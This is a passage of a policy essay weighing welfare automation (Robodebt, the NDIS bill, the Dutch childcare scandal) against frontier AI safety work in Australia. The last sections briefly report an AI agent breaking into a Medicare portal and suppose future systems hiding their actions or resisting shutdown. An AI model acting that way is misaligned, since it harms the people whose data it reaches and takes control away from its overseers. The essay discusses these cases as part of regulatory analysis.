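While the general framework was stalled, the government proposed to automate more decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disability. A 2026 bill to control the scheme's cost would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". According to the official explanation quoted by iTnews, this term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

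Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher argued against these provisions in an article that the University of Technology Sydney published on the day parliament debated them (UTS, 2026). They object that the bill would let software decide how much support a person needs, a decision that has no single right answer. They accept automation for some tasks, such as arithmetic, where a calculator is faster and more reliable than longhand. They would also worry less if the bill covered only the "low-value, routine claims" that the government had mentioned.

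Santow and Sacher also object that the bill would make mistakes harder to correct. At present, a person can ask for an internal review of an important NDIS decision, and a more senior officer then reconsiders it. For automated decisions, the bill would replace this review with a discretionary power for the agency's chief executive to intervene. They point out that where such a power has replaced internal review elsewhere, as with immigration visas, officials use it only in highly exceptional circumstances. The bill requires guidance on automation but leaves its content to the government of the day.

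Chaney's bill would do the opposite by restricting the automation of discretionary judgements. The Medical Republic reports that when she introduced it, she told parliament the government was bringing in automated tools to determine NDIS eligibility and levels of support.

Nothing on the safety side's list would settle this dispute. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can't determine whether software should make discretionary decisions, or whether a person with disability should have a right to appeal. An independent auditor could at least find out how often the software was wrong.

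### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts its funding at A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million in the first, compared with A$120 million a year for its British counterpart. The Australian institute sits within the industry department and advises but does not regulate.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) expected the institute to have its own facilities for testing the most advanced models by 30 April 2026. In July, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said it was already testing such models "with technical partners", which may fall short of the plan for its own facilities. His speech, *AI Safety Forum*, also described a project on how people can oversee and verify capable AI systems at scale. CSIRO, the national science agency, leads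 the project, and Charlton expected results later in the year. Good Ancestors had asked the government to support similar research on scalable oversight.

Good Ancestors had hoped that an institute would fulfil recommendation 17.2, but the institute has not done so. It can advise an auditor, but it cannot itself make a department open its systems to inspection.

Its staff will also have to choose between present and future harms. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* reports that when the government announced the institute, Alexander Saeri, who researches AI risk, wanted its mission statement to centre on "frontier AI risks", meaning risks from the most advanced models. Kate Conroy, the institute's head, told the July forum that she would address both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially those affecting the most marginalised people, according to Weatherall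 (2026) in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*. The institute's budget averages only about A$7.5 million a year, so assigning an analyst to examine welfare software would leave one fewer to test frontier models.

The government's response to the Medicare breach will probably lead the institute to focus more on frontier AI. Under the plan announced in November 2026, the institute's staff would independently assess the safety of AI models, while a separate regulator enforced the rules. Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people to do this work would come from, as quoted in Information Age.

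### Did safety work delay the welfare reforms?

By December 2026, 41 months had passed since the Royal Commission reported. The government didn't announce the institute until the 28th month, so the institute can't have caused the first two-thirds of the delay.

Money is unlikely to explain the rest. Chaney (2026), in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, puts the federal budget at A$735 billion, of which the institute receives about one dollar in every 100,000. A law on automated decisions needs officials to draft it and parliament to debate it, and those officials work in a different department from the institute.

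Better explanations are the order in which the government took up the commission's recommendations, the overlap with privacy law, and the choice to handle automated decisions within a larger AI programme, which may have slowed a fairly simple reform by tying it to harder ones. The NDIS bill also suggests that ministers wanted the savings from automation more than limits on it. And a law on automated decisions would bind the government's own departments, while the planned frontier standards would bind companies, most of them foreign, so the government has an obvious reason to prefer the standards.

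The critics' best evidence of displacement is that the institute, which can only advise, replaced an advisory body planned in 2024 to develop mandatory guardrails for AI. But a general reluctance to pass new AI laws would explain this at least as well as a preference for addressing long-term risks. In his July speech, Charlton said the government would rely on existing regulators and laws, strengthened where necessary.

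Some evidence points the other way. In July 2026, the government revived the framework for automated decisions as one of five "AI safety priorities", alongside workplace safety and data protection. Charlton likewise placed automated decisions about people's "financial welfare" on the nearer of two "horizons" of AI safety and misalignment on the further one. He said that neither should crowd out the other, but devoted most of his speech to the further horizon.

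Chaney makes both sets of demands. In April 2026 she called for rules on automated decisions in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, and that month she also asked for the institute's funding to rise to A$100 million a year. Her argument for the funding was partly commercial, because she thinks Australia could become a leader in AI safety and standards.

Competition for parliamentary time could increase in 2027. The government has promised legislation on frontier standards and accepted advice to consider new criminal offences, including one for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. If those bills pass while the framework for automated decisions is delayed again, critics will have their best evidence so far that work on frontier AI is displacing work on automated decisions.

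### Safety as a property of the whole organisation

Roel Dobbe's work offers a single method for studying both kinds of risk. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline used in aviation, and on the engineer Nancy Leveson's idea that safety is a property of the whole system of software, people and institutions.

Engineers who use this method start from hazards, which are states the system should never enter. They then set constraints to prevent those states, and check whether whoever controls the system can enforce them. According to Dobbe, a controller needs four things: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the ability to act on the system, the ability to observe it, and an accurate model of how it works.

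Robodebt is easy to analyse in these terms, though Dobbe doesn't do so. The hazard was a debt notice sent to someone who owed nothing. The department could act by cancelling debts or stopping the scheme. But its goal was to save money, with no effective constraint against false debts. It could not observe fortnightly earnings after it stopped contacting employers, and it modelled claimants as having steady work. A simple constraint against raising debts without evidence of fortnightly earnings would have blocked the scheme, whatever software it used.

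Dobbe discusses both SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal, but he conflates them. He writes that SyRI used statistical learning to build its profiles, but the court never established that it did. His conclusion fits the childcare case better than SyRI. He argues that nobody had considered the effect of a false accusation on a family as part of the system, so nobody set a constraint to prevent it.

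His group later examined that case in more detail. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied systems theoretic process analysis to the Dutch tax authority and found three faults that safety engineers already knew from other fields.

Several divisions recorded warnings about people in one central database, but followed different standards. Caseworkers often could not tell who had entered, changed or acted on a warning. As each division altered its own procedures, the data became less reliable for everyone.

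Another fault was a feedback loop. The authority kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and risk models sent any warning about a person on the list to a caseworker. Until 2019, the authority also used data from the list to train and test those models. People on the list therefore faced more scrutiny and were more likely to be wrongly found to have committed fraud, and they stayed on it for an average of 4.8 years.

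The last fault was a misunderstanding about a checkbox labelled "1x1". Staff ticked it to mark cases that needed further assessment, including those where someone had unknowingly filed a faulty return. Caseworkers at the national debt collection centre had been told something different and believed the tick meant proven fraud, so people lost their right to a personal payment plan.

A more accurate risk model would not have corrected the meaning of the checkbox, and a rule requiring human review would not have helped much either, because the humans were misinformed. Enbergs and colleagues therefore give critics a more exact account of institutional failure, in terms that a safety engineer would recognise. But their analysis came after the scandal, so it doesn't show that the method would have prevented it. The method also works best when managers want to find hazards, and Robodebt's senior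 officials had been told about the hazards in their scheme.

### Can rules about use contain a dangerous system?

Bristow and colleagues treat the two camps as stereotypes, but still see a real disagreement about how likely someone is to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. That disagreement leads to disputes about budgets, urgency and which regulations are proportionate. The two camps also tend to have different values. Safety research mostly aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

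One suggestion is for governments to assign different concerns to different teams. Australia has roughly done this, with one department handling automated decisions and another handling frontier AI. This lets both kinds of work proceed, but ministers still decide which department's bill goes to parliament first.

The disagreement is clearest over what the law should regulate. Most of the critics' demands are rules about how a department uses software on people, whether that software is a spreadsheet or an advanced model. Rules about the models themselves can't replace these. Robodebt's software would have passed any test for dangerous capabilities, and the planned frontier standards would not apply to it because they cover only the most sophisticated AI.

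Rules about use also have a gap, which the Medicare breach exposed. No Australian agency had chosen to use the OpenAI agent that broke into the portal, so Chaney's bill, which governs decisions by federal bodies, would not have covered it. In his July speech, Charlton urged governments to act while such behaviour was still confined to the laboratory. The breach had already happened in June, but OpenAI had not yet told the government. By November, ministers wanted standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. ABC News reports that these would include security controls at all stages of a model's development and deployment, whatever its customers used it for.

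A critic can reply that the danger came from OpenAI's decisions to run a version of the agent without the usual safeguards and give it access to the internet, rather than from the agent itself. Dobbe's method can accommodate this by including the developer in the system. The constraint might then be that no company may connect an agent to the internet without safeguards, which is again a rule about conduct.

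Such a constraint works only if the company can observe the agent and stop it. OpenAI took weeks to document what its agent had done. If a future system could hide its actions or resist being switched off, the company would lose that control, and a rule about the system's conduct would come too late. Safety advocates therefore want evidence about the model itself before anyone deploys it. Dobbe is wary of relying on that evidence. He argues that trusting a model's design to contain every safety constraint is dangerous, so people should expect models to fail and judge the safeguards around them.

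The two approaches can work together for any system that outside safeguards can contain. They call for different policies on a system capable enough to defeat those safeguards, and neither Robodebt nor the Dutch cases involved one. Someone who expects such a system will want the power to keep it from being built or released, while someone who doesn't may see that power as red tape that protects the largest AI companies from competition, as some of the critics cited by Bristow and colleagues have argued.
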